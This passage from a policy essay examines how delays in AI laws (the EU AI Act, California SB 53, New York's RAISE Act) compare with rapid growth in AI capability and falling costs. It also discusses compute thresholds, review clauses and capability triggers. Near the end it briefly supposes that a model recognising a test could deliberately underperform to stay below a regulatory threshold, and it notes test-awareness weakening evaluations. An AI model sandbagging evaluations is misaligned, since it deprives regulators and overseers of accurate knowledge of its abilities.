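The lags are only roughly comparable. The accord's December deadline applies to a promise, so "binding" means less there than in California. Publishing a safety framework, which most large developers already had, takes less preparation than showing that a hiring tool is accurate and robust. The high-risk duties also depended on 27 governments and on technical standards, while SB 53 depended on neither. The gaps in the enforcement column also have different causes. New York cannot act before January 2027, whereas Chinese offices may already have penalised companion apps without publishing the cases.

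Measuring the delay from adoption also leaves out the time spent drafting. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than six and a half years before its high-risk duties will start. The CAC published its draft rules on AI companions about seven months before the final version took effect.

### How much AI changes during a lag

If a measure of AI capability doubles every d months, a lag of L months multiplies it by 2 to the power L/d.

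METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the capability of AI agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. Its researchers give agents tasks, mostly in software, estimate how long human experts need for each, and fit a curve that relates this human time to an agent's chance of success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's "time horizon" as the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%. The time horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can manage, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

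Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's newest results on November 20. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the main figures, citing the news site The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Over the EU's 16-month postponement, that makes

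2^(16/3.6) ≈ 22.

If the best agents could finish one day's work at the start of the postponement, they could finish about a month's work (22 working days) by the end.

Cost is a second measure of AI progress. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen about 13-fold a year, halving about every 3.2 months. At that rate, it falls about 31-fold (13^(16/12)) in 16 months. If the rate holds and suppliers pass on the saving, a company that paid €10,000 for some AI work in August 2026 would pay about €330 for work of the same quality in December 2027.

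| Lag | Growth in task length | Fall in the cost of a given score |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, companion rules, White House accord (93–96 days) | 1.8-fold | about 2-fold |
| Colorado's replacement law (232 days) | 4-fold | 5-fold |
| RAISE Act (378 days) | 11-fold | 14-fold |
| The EU's postponement alone (16 months) | 22-fold | 31-fold |
| AI Act's high-risk uses, whole lag (1,267 days) | 3,000-fold | 7,400-fold |

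The last row applies recent rates to a period of more than three years, so it mostly illustrates compounding. The row for the postponement is more reliable but still uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the growth over 16 months between 16-fold and 31-fold.

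Estimates of how fast costs fall differ more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year, which would be 9- to 22-fold over 16 months. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At that slower rate, the cost of an ability that AI systems have had for two years would fall about eightfold over 16 months.

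The growth could also speed up. METR examined how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post whose title uses RSI to mean recursive self-improvement, reports METR's result that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The 3.6-month doubling time may already include some of this acceleration. If the acceleration continues, the multiples in the table are too low.

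### Neither measure is a measure of risk

METR's estimates are uncertain even as measures of capability. METR (2026) wrote in March that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that its estimates could often be off by a factor of two in either direction. From May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and its November update added much longer tasks.

Equal multiples of a time horizon don't always mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the time a task takes humans tracked its difficulty for AI much better. The doubling time is therefore more meaningful for today's models than for those of a few years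 ago.

Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) noted in January that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software and research. One model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful.

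Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' work. He extended METR's scale to September 2026 from general benchmark scores and got a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes for tasks that its staff gave to AI. Naam used a success rate of 80% for both figures, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. He also found that the real-work horizon grew much more slowly. If it doubled only once a year, it would grow 2.5-fold during the EU's 16-month delay, instead of 22-fold. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports similar evidence, since none of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own work met its standard for employees.

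How much this criticism matters depends on the danger. An attacker who uses an AI agent to break into a computer can tell at once whether it worked and can retry many times if it did not, so a 50% success rate is enough. Hacking also resembles the tasks in METR's tests, some of which come from cybersecurity. The fast doubling time is therefore a fairly good guide for cyberattacks. It is a poor guide to the risks covered by the rules that the EU postponed, such as discrimination by tools that rank job applicants. A 22-fold increase in the length of tasks that agents can complete does not make those tools 22 times more discriminatory.

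Cost is more relevant to hiring. When a tool becomes 31 times cheaper, more employers can afford to use it on more applicants, so a bias nobody has tested for reaches more people. But employers also pay recruiters to check the results, and recruiters' salaries are not falling 13-fold a year as the price of the AI is, so the number of people affected will grow much more slowly than that price falls.

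### Which requirements go out of date

Legislators often use training computation to decide which developers to regulate. A company can calculate it before training starts, and an official can check it afterwards.

| Law | Computing threshold | Other criteria | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most advanced models | 10^25 operations | The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold | The Commission |
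| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning | Main duties only above $500 million in revenue | The legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Main duties only above $500 million in revenue | The legislature |

A fixed computing threshold becomes less useful over time for two reasons. Computing gets cheaper, so each year more companies exceed the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less training, so a dangerous model can stay below the threshold. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. If an ability required 10^26 operations in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, a developer could reach it with about 10^25 by early 2028. That would be around the EU's threshold but far below California's and New York's.

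The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer. SB 53's training threshold counts the computation used for fine-tuning, but not the computation used to answer users.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no computing threshold. This definition will not go out of date, but a company could not use it to tell whether a law applied to its next model. A computing threshold is still useful as a quick first filter if officials can add models it misses. Of the three laws, only the EU's gives officials that power.

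Fixed sums of money go out of date too. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.002% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year. The EU's maximum for model providers is a share of turnover, so it grows with the company.

Lists of uses and risks also become outdated as the technology changes. EU legislators had to add general-purpose models to the AI Act while drafting it, and a ban on non-consensual sexual images two years after adopting it. China's list of chatbot risks still leaves out loss of control.

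Tests named in laws probably become outdated fastest. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), found that models reach near-top scores within months on tests meant to stay difficult for years. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to favour human experts, the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year. If a law required a certain score on such a test, officials would soon be unable to use the scores to tell models apart. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, which makes even new tests less reliable.

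Duties to assess, report and update last longer because they do not depend on a particular technology. SB 53 requires developers to describe their safety tests, and those descriptions should change as their models do. A duty to report incidents within 72 hours will make as much sense in 2030 as it does now, although the definition of an incident can fail, as California's did within a year.

These durable duties are also easy to satisfy on paper, as Bullock's example of xAI's short framework showed, while a fixed threshold or test score is easy to check. A legislature therefore has to give up some durability or some ease of enforcement. It can reduce the loss by writing into law the parts that officials can easily check, such as the deadline and the duty to publish, and leaving the choice of tests to a body that can revise them every few months.

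### Is delay dangerous?

The argument against delay is that AI systems can do more harm as they become more capable and cheaper, and a rule prevents none of that harm until it applies. Some effects also outlast the delay. The AI Act's exemption for older systems can indefinitely cover hiring tools sold before December 2027, and nobody can recall an openly published model once people have downloaded it.

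The strength of this argument depends mainly on whether the rule would have worked. If companies could satisfy a rule with a vague document, delaying it does little harm, however fast AI improves.

A common reply is that early rules can be wrong. SB 53's definition of an incident, for example, did not cover the Hugging Face hack, and the Chinese agencies dropped a requirement for a human to take over that companion services could hardly have met. Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act too early can get stuck with ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence leave people unprotected.

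But postponing a rule does not show whether it is wrong. Colorado's impact assessments never took effect, so two years of waiting produced no evidence on whether they would have revealed discrimination in hiring or lending. California learned more from its mistake because its law was already in force when the hack happened, and within weeks OpenAI was asking for changes. The risk of error is a good reason to delay duties that are expensive to undo, such as redesigning a medical device, but a weak reason to delay reporting duties, which a legislature can easily correct.

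Opponents of haste also point out that companies often comply before anyone enforces a rule, which is true of the largest developers. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, before any of the three state laws had taken effect. Some may have been preparing for the EU's duties for model providers, which began that August, but that is also compliance before enforcement.

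The same companies decide what to leave out when no one can compel them to disclose it. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to study the acceleration of its research, then redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. Smaller and less visible companies are even less likely to comply early. In New York City, researchers found few published bias audits even after enforcement of the hiring law had begun. Voluntary compliance therefore makes the delays in frontier AI laws somewhat less worrying, but it offers almost no reassurance about delays in the EU's high-risk duties, which will apply to many ordinary employers.

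Only a few developers train the most capable models, so a government can reach them quickly. The White House got six to sign, and the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies at once. This advantage is temporary, because capable models soon run on home computers. In a 2025 review of its research, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. If that holds for dangerous abilities, a government has about a year to deal with each one through a handful of companies before anyone with a good home computer can have it. The benchmarks behind this finding mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and small models may lag further in long tasks such as a complex cyberattack. Even so, 387 days between the start of a duty and the first request for information is long compared with a window of about a year.

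### Quicker ways to change a rule

Governments can shorten some delays by letting officials update a rule without passing a new law. Under the AI Act, the Commission may change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which becomes law unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Digital Omnibus took eight months from proposal to publication, long enough for METR's measure to grow almost fivefold, compared with 1.8-fold in three months. The Commission also needs time to prepare a delegated act, and it is not required to start one.

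The Commission can use the same power to change the list of high-risk uses, but it may only add uses in areas already listed, such as employment and education. Covering a danger in a new area still requires a new law. California's legislature refused to delegate even the definition of a covered company. New York's office can issue regulations, but a regulation cannot normally change a threshold in the statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, a quick update could only shrink the group of companies covered.

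Emergency powers, such as the Commission's power to block a release or the 45-day suspension in the FRONTIER Act, are faster still. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so 45 days would be enough for a first assessment and probably a second opinion. But officials can use these powers only if they already know about the danger, and they may not know if the company has only used the model internally. An emergency order also depends on one official's judgement, and pressure from industry or another government is strongest just before a big release.

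Review clauses require a government to reconsider a rule by a set date. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature can ignore the recommendations. A review can also loosen a rule, because opponents can prepare for a fixed date. Colorado's postponements worked in much the same way, since each new start date was a chance to reopen the text.

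A duty that depends on capability would start when a model crossed a threshold, whatever the date. If METR's estimate of that capability is off by a factor of two, the duty would start one doubling too early or too late, which is 3.6 months at the current pace. ErnestScribbler's largest systematic error, a factor of 2.3, would shift the start by 4.3 months. Both shifts are much shorter than the EU's 16-month postponement. A more serious problem than measurement error is that a model that recognises a test can deliberately perform worse and stay below the threshold.

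If a law has a capability trigger, someone also has to decide when a model or company has crossed it. Anthropic's safety policy has a trigger for when AI has doubled the company's pace of progress, compared with the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. In a securities filing in autumn 2026, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. METR found that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A law could avoid such a dispute by having an outside body decide and by starting the duties whenever a company withholds the evidence that body needs.
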